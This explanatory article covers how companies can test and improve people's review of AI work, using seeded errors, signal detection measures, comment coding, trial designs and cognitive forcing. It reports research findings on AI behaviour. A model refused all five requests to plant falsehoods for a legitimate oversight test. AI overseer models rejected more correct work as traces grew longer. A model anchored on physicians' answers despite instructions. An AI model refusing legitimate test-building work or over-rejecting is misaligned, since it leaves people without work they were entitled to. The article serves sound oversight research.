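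Airports have used seeded errors for years. Software projects images of guns or explosives onto X-rays of real luggage, and a screener who spots one learns at once that it was a test. Besides measuring performance, the method makes threats appear more often, which changes how people search, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. Searchers report fewer targets, both real and imagined, when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

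If a fifth of the outputs in a test are wrong, reviewers who normally see one wrong output in fifty will probably catch a larger share of the errors than they do in their normal work. At the more realistic error rate of 2%, a company needs 2,000 outputs to include 40 errors. It can spread these over several months of ordinary work, or use a higher error rate and compare results only between tests with the same rate.

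### Making the errors realistic

If the planted errors are typing mistakes, the test measures proofreading. The best planted errors are probably modeled on the company's own past mistakes, especially those discovered late. Another approach is to break the rules the work should follow. To train junior doctors in peer review, *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* put ten errors into each manuscript by violating published reporting guidelines. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how much time AI saves, used mistakes typical of financial work, such as a figure from the wrong period, a figure from another company, or two swapped digits.

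AI systems also make characteristic mistakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial test, still in development, of how well people work with AI. Its developers plant two kinds of error that are common in machine-written summaries: content that the source doesn't support, and omissions. They first told the model to state a falsehood, but it refused in all five attempts and sometimes explained why, which revealed the error. Now a program alters the draft after the model has written it.

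Reviewers may recognize an altered draft by an awkward transition or a change of style, so the company can make harmless alterations to some of the correct outputs as well. It can also alter the input instead of the output, so that the agent writes the entire reasoning trace itself. For the recruiter's test, it could put nine unreadable scans into the folder, run the agent, and keep the runs in which the agent fails to mention them.

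Reviewers must be able to find the error with the materials they have, but preferably not from the output alone. *Counting the Bandages* gave an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, financial drafts and a tool that showed one line of the original statement at a time. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors without the tool, 32% with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each figure comes from only 25 drafts, and an AI reviewer's results don't show how people would behave. Still, the result confirms that nobody could find these errors by reading only the draft, just as a recruiter who reads only the trace can't discover the nine missing applicants.

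The company also has to decide whether reviewers may use a second AI system during the test. When Peh and colleagues gave their model a source and a draft containing errors, it corrected every error in all fifteen runs. A reviewer who pasted both into a chatbot could pass such a test without reading either. That may be a good way to work, but the score would then measure the chatbot as much as the reviewer.

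As Gan and Gan point out, a test with seeded errors measures only how well people detect the kinds of error it contains. A company should report the results for each kind separately, because reviewers can score well on average while missing almost every omission.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and *F* the share of correct outputs they reject. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, converts *H* and *F* into values for sensitivity and the criterion. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task.

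The theory assumes that every output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects it if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. Levels of suspicion form a bell curve for correct outputs and a second curve of the same width, further to the right, for wrong ones. Sensitivity, *d′* (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the centres.

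Nobody can observe these curves, but *H* and *F* are enough to work out both quantities. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) = 0 and *z*(0.05) = −1.64. If the curve for correct outputs has its centre at 0 and the threshold lies at *k*, then *z*(*F*) = −*k* and *z*(*H*) = *d′* − *k*. It follows that:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

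A reviewer who can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones rejects both equally often, which gives a *d′* of 0. A positive *c* means the reviewer is reluctant to reject, and a negative *c* means the reviewer rejects readily.

Suppose a company tests its recruiters on 200 shortlists, 40 wrong and 160 correct. It then tries two scripts, each on a new set of 200. All the numbers are invented.

| | Before | Script A | Script B |
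|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong shortlists rejected (of 40) | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Correct shortlists rejected (of 160) | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| *H* | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| *F* | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity *d′* | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.90 |
| Criterion *c* | 1.08 | 0.29 | 0.70 |

Both scripts double the number of errors recruiters catch, but only script B makes them better at telling wrong shortlists from correct ones. With script A, recruiters also reject four times as many correct shortlists. Their sensitivity hardly changes, while their criterion falls from 1.08 to 0.29, which means they reject shortlists more readily. Telling them to be stricter might have had the same effect. A company that counted only the errors caught would rate the two scripts equally.

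Script A could still be worth using. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common errors are and how much harm misses and false alarms do. In the test, script A catches 12 more errors but raises 24 more false alarms, or two for each extra error caught. If only 5% of shortlists are wrong in everyday work, the same *H* and *F* mean 9.5 more false alarms for each extra error caught. The script is then worth using only if a missed error does more than 9.5 times as much harm as a needless rejection. That seems doubtful for a shortlist but likely for a command that could delete a customer database.

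Small tests give imprecise results. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 wrong and 100 correct cases measure *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25. The same method gives a standard error of roughly 0.25 for the recruiters' test. The improvement with script B, from 1.12 to 1.90, therefore has a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 1.5, which barely excludes zero. Halving the uncertainty requires four times as many cases.

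The formulas don't work if reviewers reject all of the wrong outputs or none of the correct ones, because *z* is infinite at 0 and 1. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of outputs before dividing.

The same calculation makes earlier findings easier to compare. The online workers in the experiment by Park and colleagues had a sensitivity of about 1.5 for contradictions but only about 0.75 for omissions. The experts in *EduPanel* had a sensitivity of about 1.1, close to that of the invented recruiters before they had a script. These values are rough because they come from pooling people whose thresholds probably differed.

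### AI overseers that rejected correct work

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) shows how misleading accuracy can be when it is the only measure. In the study, five language models checked another assistant's restaurant recommendations. No human overseers took part. A user asked for a restaurant that met several conditions, such as low price, good food and good service. The overseeing model saw the candidate restaurants, excerpts from customer reviews and the assistant's recommendation, which either met every condition or violated exactly one. The excerpts always included the one that revealed any violation.

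The researchers varied the trace that came with the recommendation. Every overseer judged recommendations with no trace, with a four-step summary, and with a detailed walk through each condition. A fourth version, the most elaborate, added a claim to have double-checked one condition, and this claim was false whenever the recommendation was wrong. The study yielded 4,551 usable judgments. The table gives the results for the half of the design in which the excerpts weren't labeled with the restaurant they described.

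| Trace | Accuracy | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.99 | 0.39 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 75% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 70% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| With claim of double-checking | 70% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseer models caught nearly every error whatever the trace looked like, but they rejected more and more correct recommendations as the traces grew more elaborate. This over-rejection lowered their accuracy, and the drop alone could be mistaken for evidence that long traces had led the models to miss errors.

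About 60% of the overseer's false alarms cited uncertainty about which restaurant an excerpt described. Labels eliminated this complaint and cut the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds. With labels, three of the five models still rejected more correct work as the traces became more elaborate. The other two, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, showed little change.

Chen and colleagues' test was too easy to establish their conclusion that sensitivity stayed the same. Each row covers about 285 wrong recommendations, and the last two rows have no misses. The *d′* values in those two rows therefore depend on the correction for extreme shares, and would have been higher in a larger test without misses. The rise in false alarms doesn't depend on the correction. The researchers note that a hidden error might have given a different result.

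People may well react in the opposite way. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, confident wording made human readers detect fewer errors. This is a practical reason to keep the trace format the same throughout a test of review scripts. Otherwise, a change in *H* or *F* could come from the trace and not from the script.

### The quality of the objections

*H* and *F* measure whether reviewers decide correctly, but not why. A recruiter may reject a wrong shortlist for a bad reason, or write careful objections to the wrong step. To find out how a script affects reviewers' reasoning, a company can code a sample of their comments.

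CSCL researchers often use Weinberger and Fischer's 2006 framework, which covers how much each person contributes (participation), how well they apply ideas to the case (the epistemic dimension), how they build their claims (argument structure), and how they respond to others (social modes). In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned the last three into indices and applied them to 3,160 chat messages from groups of three, some of which included an AI posing as a person.

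**Epistemic adequacy** is the share of a person's reasoning that correctly applies a principle to the case. The rest consists of misapplied principles, everyday notions, restated facts, and principles discussed without reference to the case.

*Epistemic adequacy = correct applications ÷ all statements that reason about the subject*

**Argument quality** is the share of claims that come with grounds.

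*Argument quality = claims with grounds ÷ all claims*

The formula printed in the paper omits claims that have grounds but no qualification from the denominator. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the text refers to all claims, and the printed formula would give 984 ÷ 882, or more than 1, for all messages combined. Dividing 984 by all 1,718 claims gives 0.57.

**Transactivity** is the average score for how a person responds to others. A new idea that ignores what others wrote earns 1 point, a question 2, quick agreement 3, building on someone's reasoning 4, and challenging it 5.

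*Transactivity = total points ÷ number of statements*

Suppose the recruiter sends the agent this comment: "A fair shortlist covers every applicant, and yours leaves out nine of the eighty, so it can't go to the manager. The first two names are right. Candidate three will probably leave within a year, because people from large firms get bored. Which files could you not open?" Yan and colleagues gave each chat message one code per dimension. A review comment is longer, so it makes sense to code it sentence by sentence.

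| Sentence | Epistemic | Argument | Social mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair shortlist covers every applicant… | Principle, correctly applied | Claim with grounds | Challenge (5) |
| The first two names are right. | Facts of the case only | Bare claim | Quick agreement (3) |
| Candidate three will probably leave… | Everyday notion | Claim with grounds and a qualification | New idea (1) |
| Which files could you not open? | Coordination, does not count | No claim | Question (2) |

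One of the three sentences of reasoning about the subject applies a principle correctly, so epistemic adequacy is 0.33. Two of the three claims have grounds, so argument quality is 0.67. Transactivity is 11 ÷ 4, or 2.75.

Of the three indices, only epistemic adequacy depends on whether the reviewer is right. If the recruiter had miscounted and the agent had left nobody out, the first sentence would still be a challenge with grounds, so argument quality and transactivity would stay the same, but epistemic adequacy would drop to zero.

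Epistemic adequacy was also the only measure that predicted accuracy. The groups ranked twelve items by their usefulness after a plane crash in the cold, and Yan and colleagues compared each person's final ranking with that of experts. Among 203 participants, those with higher epistemic adequacy made smaller errors (p = 0.001), even after the researchers adjusted for each person's earlier performance. An increase of ten percentage points in epistemic adequacy was associated with an error about 1.6 points smaller, compared with an average error of 38. Word count (p = 0.52) and transactivity (p = 0.50) did not predict accuracy. Higher argument quality was weakly associated with larger errors, but this may be chance (p = 0.08).

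People who reason correctly about an item can be expected to rank it correctly too, and the result doesn't prove that better reasoning caused the better rankings. But it is a reason to be wary of scoring reviewers on the length or form of their comments. Another drawback of using transactivity here is that quick agreement scores higher than an original observation. To discourage rubber-stamping, a company would do better to report the share of statements that build on or challenge the agent's reasoning, which is one in four in the recruiter's comment.

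Coding takes time and requires people who know the right answers. In the study by Yan and colleagues, two trained coders coded every message without knowing which kind of group it came from, and they agreed closely. A company can code just a random sample of comments if its coders don't know which script the reviewer used. It would first have to remove any prompts that appear in the text, since these revealed the script to the coders in Munich.

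### Comparing two scripts fairly

The invented recruiters took the same kind of test before and after they received a script. This comparison is weak evidence even when the numbers are large, because the agent, the applicants or the workload may have changed in the meantime. If recruiters choose their own script, the most conscientious ones may all choose the same one. To deal with both problems, the company can randomly assign recruiters to script A, script B or no script, and have all three groups work over the same weeks. Every planted error should appear equally often in each group, so that no group gets easier errors. The company should also record how long each review takes, since recruiters may catch more errors with a script simply because they spend longer on each review.

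If scripts are randomly assigned to each shortlist, so that every recruiter uses both script A and script B, what recruiters learn from one script carries over to the next shortlist. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows that this design gives biased results when people's behaviour changes with experience, even though it may seem more efficient. The paper is about algorithmic advice, but the same logic applies to scripts. Of the 274 randomised trials of such advice that it reviewed, only 51 took repeated exposure into account.

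Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects. Suppose that in the fifth week of a trial, recruiters who have never had a script reject 30% of the wrong shortlists. Those using one for the first time that week reject 60%, and those who have used one for all five weeks reject 45%. Those who used one for four weeks and then lost access to it reject 35%.

| Effect | Who is compared in week five | Change in *H* |
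|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First-time users with people who never had the script | +30 points |
| Habituation | Five-week users with first-time users | −15 points |
| Global | Five-week users with people who never had the script | +15 points |
| Skilling | People who lost the script with people who never had it | +5 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. In this invented case, a one-day trial would have shown twice the benefit that remained after five weeks. The company should make the same four comparisons for *F*, in case reviewers merely became more suspicious and then relaxed again.

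Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all four effects. Some people always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. A five-week trial with this design needs at least ten reviewers, one for each possible schedule, and far more for useful precision. When there are few people, they suggest a simpler design in which each person either has the tool or goes without it throughout. A small company could use the simpler design, test everyone in the first and last weeks, then withdraw the scripts and test everyone again.

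Gan and Gan describe a medical case that shows why the test without support matters. After several clinics introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed. A script that does the reviewer's thinking could conceivably have a similar effect, and it would stay hidden as long as the script was in use.

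The last test should come months after reviewers stop using the scripts, and it should use errors they haven't seen before. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* cites a journal whose self-study package helped reviewers find slightly more errors in manuscripts, but the improvement had disappeared six months later.

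## Decide when the reviewer sees the AI's answer

Once a company can measure how well its reviewers check, it can test changes to the review screen, and the order in which information appears is among the easiest things to change. The recruiter's screen shows the shortlist and the three pages of reasoning together. The company could instead have the recruiter make their own choice first, delay the shortlist by half a minute, or keep it closed until the recruiter asks for it. All three are forms of cognitive forcing, meant mainly to weaken anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

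| Order | What it should prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and reasoning together | Wasted effort when the AI is right | The reviewer may anchor on the answer before looking at anything else |
| Reviewer commits first | Anchoring on the AI's answer | The reviewer has to do part of the work, and may then cling to the result |
| Answer after a delay | Instant agreement | Waiting time, whether or not the reviewer thinks: 30 seconds on each of 200 items adds up to 100 minutes |
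| Answer on request | Resistance to advice that arrives before the person wants it | Almost no time, but the reviewer can ask at once |

In experiments, people can usually finish the task without requesting the AI's answer. But a recruiter has to open the AI's shortlist to approve it, so showing the answer "on request" only lets a reviewer choose how long to wait before seeing it.

### An experiment with plates of food

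*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared all four orders. In the study, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten options. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of the questions, the AI's error was an omission, much like the recruiter's nine missing scans. It had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

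Two designs showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Of the three forcing designs, one made people answer first and then revise, one made them wait 30 seconds while the message "AI is processing the image" was displayed, and one made them click a button to see the suggestion. A sixth condition had no AI. The table covers only the questions on which the AI was wrong.

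| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI on what to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI on the whole decision | – | 30% | 26% |
| Got the whole decision right | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance when people chose what to remove. For the whole decision, the difference between 30% and 26% was not significant. Even with forcing, people did much worse on these questions than people who worked without the misleading AI.

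Overall, forcing made no significant difference. People got the whole decision right 33% of the time with it and 35% without it. Since they did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The reported averages imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with 72% when they saw the suggestion at once.

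The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having reviewers commit to an answer first over making them wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, though the ratings differed less than this suggests. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but no harder to do the task with. Their trust in the system and their wish to use it were only slightly lower, and those differences could be chance. The conclusion rests more on the finding that people who trusted and liked the system less did better when it was wrong, but this correlation could equally mean that people who notice errors lose trust.

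The researchers also divided participants by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct whole decisions from 2% to 11% among people who scored high, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest. On the simpler choice of what to remove, the two groups gained almost equally, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The researchers tested each group separately, so the results don't establish that one gained more than the other. Still, a company should check whether a forced step helps only reviewers who would have thought hard anyway.

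### Later tests with professionals and language models

Experts who record their own answer before seeing the AI's seem to resist the AI more, including when it is right. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's findings together with the image, while the others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was correct, and rarely revised their diagnosis when the AI disagreed. They were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion in those cases, and found the AI less useful.

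This looks like a change in the criterion, with little sign of better sensitivity. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, yet those who saw its findings immediately did only marginally better, because they also adopted its mistakes. The order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings. Committing first took no extra time overall, which is encouraging, but 19 people are too few to settle any of this.

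The best test with a language model also comes from medicine. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Some physicians saw the model's diagnosis before giving their own, and others gave their own diagnosis first and could then revise it. Both groups could see a comparison of the two opinions and discuss it with the model.

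Physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 85%, and those who committed to their own answer first scored 82%, a difference that may be due to chance. Those who committed first had scored 75% before they saw the model's answer. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (p = 0.026). Committing first added 57 seconds to the roughly ten and a half minutes each case took, but this difference may also be due to chance.

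The result does not show that reviewers should always see the answer first. The model alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it, so following its answer was usually a good idea. The researchers planted no errors to test how well physicians caught them.

They also found a drawback to committing first. When the model saw the physician's diagnoses, it anchored on them, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it had not. A company that asks reviewers to commit first should therefore keep their answers out of the AI's input until the AI has finished its own work. Otherwise, reviewers may mistake a repetition of their own answers for an independent opinion.

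Having people answer before they see the AI's prediction failed most clearly in *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026). The study asked 300 online participants to imagine working in a university's student support office. They saw the grades, family background and tuition debts of 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave the wrong prediction for four of the students. Half the participants saw its prediction immediately, and half had to answer first. Answering first did not reduce overreliance on the AI and, according to the researchers, increased it.

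The format of the task may explain the conflict with the food experiment. A person choosing alone among ten ingredients will rarely make the same mistake as the AI. But when there are only two possible answers, anyone who misjudges a student alone will agree with the AI if it is also wrong, and its answer will then seem to confirm the mistake. In a trial run, people got about 30% of such predictions wrong without help. If this explanation is right, reviewers should commit to something specific, such as five names or a number, rather than "looks fine" or "looks wrong".

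Explanations increased participants' reported trust only when participants answered before seeing the AI's answer. But reported trust was only weakly related to whether people followed the AI, so a company can't use a trust survey to decide whether reviewers should answer first.

Most of these experiments differ from AI review in what the AI produces. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that studies of reliance have typically used models that predict a single label. A participant can compare "drops out" with their own prediction in a second, but a recruiter has to find the relevant claims in three pages of prose. Committing to an answer first might help the recruiter more, because they would know what to look for, or less, because the differences are harder to see.

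### When a check is worth the effort

Changing the order doesn't help when people skip a check simply because it takes too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. In five experiments, 731 participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path it proposed went through a wall.

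Without explanations, people relied on wrong suggestions more in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's path on the maze reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where solving the puzzle alone was hardest. It made no clear difference in small or medium-sized mazes, though the researchers had predicted that it would help in medium-sized ones. When the AI gave its path in words ("left, up, right"), people were no better at rejecting wrong suggestions than with no explanation. Paying people 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent reduced overreliance. In a version tried by only 15 people, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody followed the wrong suggestions.

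The researchers describe the trade-off in words, but a simple formula captures its main idea. A check is worth making if

*C* < *p* × *q* × *L*

where *C* is the effort of checking, *p* is how likely the reviewer thinks it is that the AI is wrong, *q* is the chance that the check will find the error, and *L* is what a missed error would cost the reviewer. In this invented example, the recruiter measures effort and losses in minutes.

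| Check | *p* | *q* | *L* | Expected saving | *C* | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare all 80 applications with the shortlist | 10% | 80% | 60 | 4.8 | 40 | No |
| The same, but a missed error costs ten times as much | 10% | 80% | 600 | 48 | 40 | Yes |
| Read a list of files the agent could not open | 10% | 50% | 60 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| The same, but the recruiter thinks the agent almost never fails | 1% | 50% | 60 | 0.3 | 1 | No |

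The list of unopened files finds fewer errors than the full comparison, but the recruiter will probably use it because it takes only a minute. The last row shows how a good record can weaken the recruiter's reason to do even a quick check. *L* includes only what the recruiter loses, but nine applicants whose files nobody read also lose something, so a check that isn't worth the recruiter's time may still be well worth the company's time.

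Committing first changes the calculation because the recruiter does the hard part, choosing five names, before seeing the agent's shortlist. Comparing the two lists then takes a minute. But the recruiter can avoid this effort by typing the first five names in the folder, and nothing in the formula prevents that.

An account like this can explain almost any result afterwards, because nobody can directly observe a participant's mental effort. So in their last experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much money an explanation was worth to people. As predicted, people valued it more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to understand. The mazes also made checking unusually easy, because a highlighted path always exposed the error. A reasoning trace is more like the written directions that didn't help.

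The effort of checking also helps make sense of partial explanations, which leave something out for people to work out themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

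The cost account would predict roughly this result for tasks like these. Someone who sees the complete reasoning for a path can presumably check it by adding up the lengths, and hiding part of it only makes the check longer. In the food experiment, by contrast, the full explanation gave figures for the suggested replacements, but the error was in an ingredient missing from the list. A company therefore has little reason to hide parts of a trace from its reviewers and would do better to add the information that makes an error easy to see.

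### Preparing alone before a discussion

Teachers use a form of committing first when they have students prepare alone before talking to anyone. This is meant to let students form a view without social pressure and bring ideas that an early discussion would have crowded out. Scheuer, McLaren and colleagues (2011), in *Scripting Collaboration*, tried it in a philosophy course at Carnegie Mellon University, using two texts on the ethics of global warming. One argued that the United States has a duty to cut emissions, and the other argued that the money needed would do more good elsewhere.

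Eight pairs of students worked together in both sessions. Another 22 students worked alone in the first session, where they restated one text's argument, rebutted the other's and decided which was more convincing. Two weeks later, the researchers paired each of them with someone who had reached the opposite conclusion, and told them to review each other's answers and look for weaknesses before writing a joint position.

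The prepared pairs wrote an average of 4.27 chat messages that developed or rebutted an argument, compared with 0.75 for the others. Both groups made about the same number of simple points for or against a text, but the prepared pairs did so in one joint session instead of two. Pairs without the script tended to agree quickly. In one chat, a student asked which author they should choose, the partner named one, and the student replied "ok good we agree". The partner mentioned a weakness in the rejected text only afterwards.

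The experiment can't show how much of this came from individual preparation, because the prepared students were also paired with someone who disagreed and were instructed to criticise. The researchers also didn't assign students at random. The two groups came from different classes, and the prepared students were mostly in their first two years, while the others were mostly further on. The messages varied widely from pair to pair, and the paper doesn't report how much students learned or whether their conclusions were better.

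A recruiter who has already chosen five candidates can compare them with the agent's shortlist, just as students who had written down a position could compare it with their partner's. But Scheuer and colleagues made sure that the partners disagreed, whereas an agent's shortlist may match the recruiter's for good or bad reasons. Preparation can also use up the time meant for the task, as filling in the boxes seems to have done for students who worked alone in Munich. The recruiter probably needs to write down only a few names and a reason for each.

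### When the reviewer could not have produced the answer

All of this assumes that the reviewer could do the task at least roughly. Suppose the agent instead forecasts how many employees will leave next year, using statistical methods the recruiter never learned. If asked for a forecast first, the recruiter would be guessing, and sticking to that guess, as the radiologists stuck to their diagnoses, would make the decision worse.

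The food experiment suggests the same limit. Without AI, people removed the right ingredient about half the time but got the whole decision right in only 18% of cases. Forcing significantly reduced overreliance on the AI for choosing which ingredient to remove, which people could often do alone, but not for the whole decision, which they usually got wrong.

The recruiter could still commit to some things before opening the forecast:

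- **Criteria.** The forecast must cover every department and count retirements separately.
- **Expected failure points.** The agent may count people twice if they moved between departments, or treat last year's merger as a normal year.
- **A rough estimate.** About 12% left last year, so anything outside 8% to 16% needs an explanation.

This requires knowledge of the company rather than statistics, and the recruiter may have that knowledge while the agent may lack it. If the forecast comes out at 31%, the recruiter has a specific question. The estimate should prompt that question but not decide the matter, because the surprising forecast may be correct.

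The evidence for this substitute is indirect and rather weak. In the nearest experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks in which GPT-4o had already produced a plan and a draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step, or steps unrelated to the task. Participants never wrote the text themselves. They rated how ready the plan and draft were, then rated them again. Between the ratings, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in a step of the plan, and another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

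According to the abstract, the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. That comparison is with the what-if question, which had the highest rate of overreliance. Neither question alone nor the two combined differed significantly from the "Proceed" button.

A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the paper's raw figures. It gives the assumptions group lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group, although the assumptions group had the highest raw accuracy. It also makes the tasks with errors look easier than the others, even though people did worse on them. If the codes for accurate and inaccurate answers were swapped in that analysis, that would explain both reversals, and the adjusted result would favour the assumptions question. As published, the result can't support a conclusion for or against the question.

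Participants also answered these questions after reading the plan and draft, which could already have anchored their judgment. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about criteria or estimates that a reviewer writes down before reading them.

Another option is to split the task into steps. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) describes a fact-checking experiment in which people made a decision at each intermediate step alongside the AI, instead of judging only the final answer. This helped in some situations, such as when the AI's advice was misleading, but its success depended on people getting the intermediate decisions right. The recruiter can't produce the forecast but may be able to tell whether the agent counted the right employees. Splitting the task doesn't help with steps that only a statistician could judge.

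The maze experiments offer firmer support for making the AI's explanation easy to check. In the largest mazes, where people most needed help, an easily checked explanation reduced overreliance without any forced step. For the forecast, the company's software could show the number of employees in the payroll system beside the number in the agent's analysis. If the two differ, the recruiter can see that something is wrong without understanding the method.

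## Assign someone to disagree

A script that changes when the reviewer sees the AI's answer still relies on the reviewer to object, and people rarely do. The students in Beijing, for example, almost never challenged their AI teammates. A script can instead give someone the role of disagreeing.

Assigning someone to disagree makes criticism a duty, so others notice when it is missing. It also makes disagreement less awkward. A recruiter who holds up a shortlist that the manager wants by noon has to justify the delay, unless the company has asked them to criticize the list. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes group discussions with an AI devil's advocate, which was told to argue against the prevailing view whatever its merits. One junior member said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Other participants complained that the AI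 often spoke at the wrong moment.

A company can assign the disagreement to people, to AI systems or to both.

| Arrangement | With the recruiter's shortlist | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer as critic | The recruiter must write the best objection to the list before approving it | A token objection |
| Critic and defender | One recruiter attacks the list and a colleague defends it | Twice the staff time |
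| Different evidence | One recruiter has the applications, another has the trace, and they compare | Each assumes the other has checked |
| AI critic | A second AI argues against the list | It invents faults, or talks the recruiter out of a correct decision |
| AI debate | Two AIs argue for and against the list, and the recruiter decides | The wrong side argues better |

### A contrarian in the chat

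The most striking result in favour of assigned disagreement comes from Yan and colleagues, whose indices for scoring comments appeared earlier. They put 212 people into 92 groups of three. In 28 groups, all three members were human, and in the other 64, the third was GPT-5 posing as a person. They instructed GPT-5 to be supportive in half of those 64 groups and contrarian in the other half. Participants knew only that they would work with two other "students".

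The task was the plane-crash survival ranking described earlier. Everyone ranked the twelve items alone, discussed them with the group for ten minutes, and then ranked them alone again. The error score is the sum of how many places each item is from its position in an expert ranking. Someone who puts the compass first, when the experts put it eleventh, gets ten points for the compass.

The contrarian AI had instructions to challenge or dismiss suggestions, interrupt consensus and be blunt. The supportive AI had to praise ideas, invite opinions and disagree gently. Both wrote about the same amount, and neither made the human members write less.

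| Third member | Groups | Average error afterwards | Adjusted difference from all-human groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 28 | 43.2 | – |
| Supportive AI | 32 | 37.3 | −3.9 (p = 0.06) |
| Contrarian AI | 32 | 32.5 | −9.7 (p < 0.001) |

The contrarian effect is large, with a 95% interval of about −13.8 to −5.7. But three features of the experiment make the result hard to apply to the review of AI work.

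The AI may have helped simply because it knew the answers. Before the discussion, participants had an average error of 46.1, barely better than the 47.7 expected from ranking the items at random, so people in the all-human groups had almost nothing to learn from each other. GPT-5's training data probably included the exercise, since it comes from a textbook published in 1987. Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the supportive AI was the same model and helped less. But the supportive AI was told to build consensus, so it may have kept quiet when the group was wrong, while the contrarian AI insisted on its own answers.

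The adjusted figure also points towards knowledge as the explanation. It accounts for how well each member reasoned in the chat, as measured by the study's indices, but is almost as large as the unadjusted gap of 10.7. If the contrarian had helped mainly by making people reason better, the adjustment should have removed more of the gap, unless the indices missed the improvement. Contrarian groups argued more, but the coded messages include those from the AI, which had been told to argue.

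Also, fewer than three in ten members correctly identified the AI they were arguing with. In a review, the reviewer would know that the critic was an AI told to object, and might discount what it wrote. Yan and colleagues recommend comparing hidden with disclosed AI teammates.

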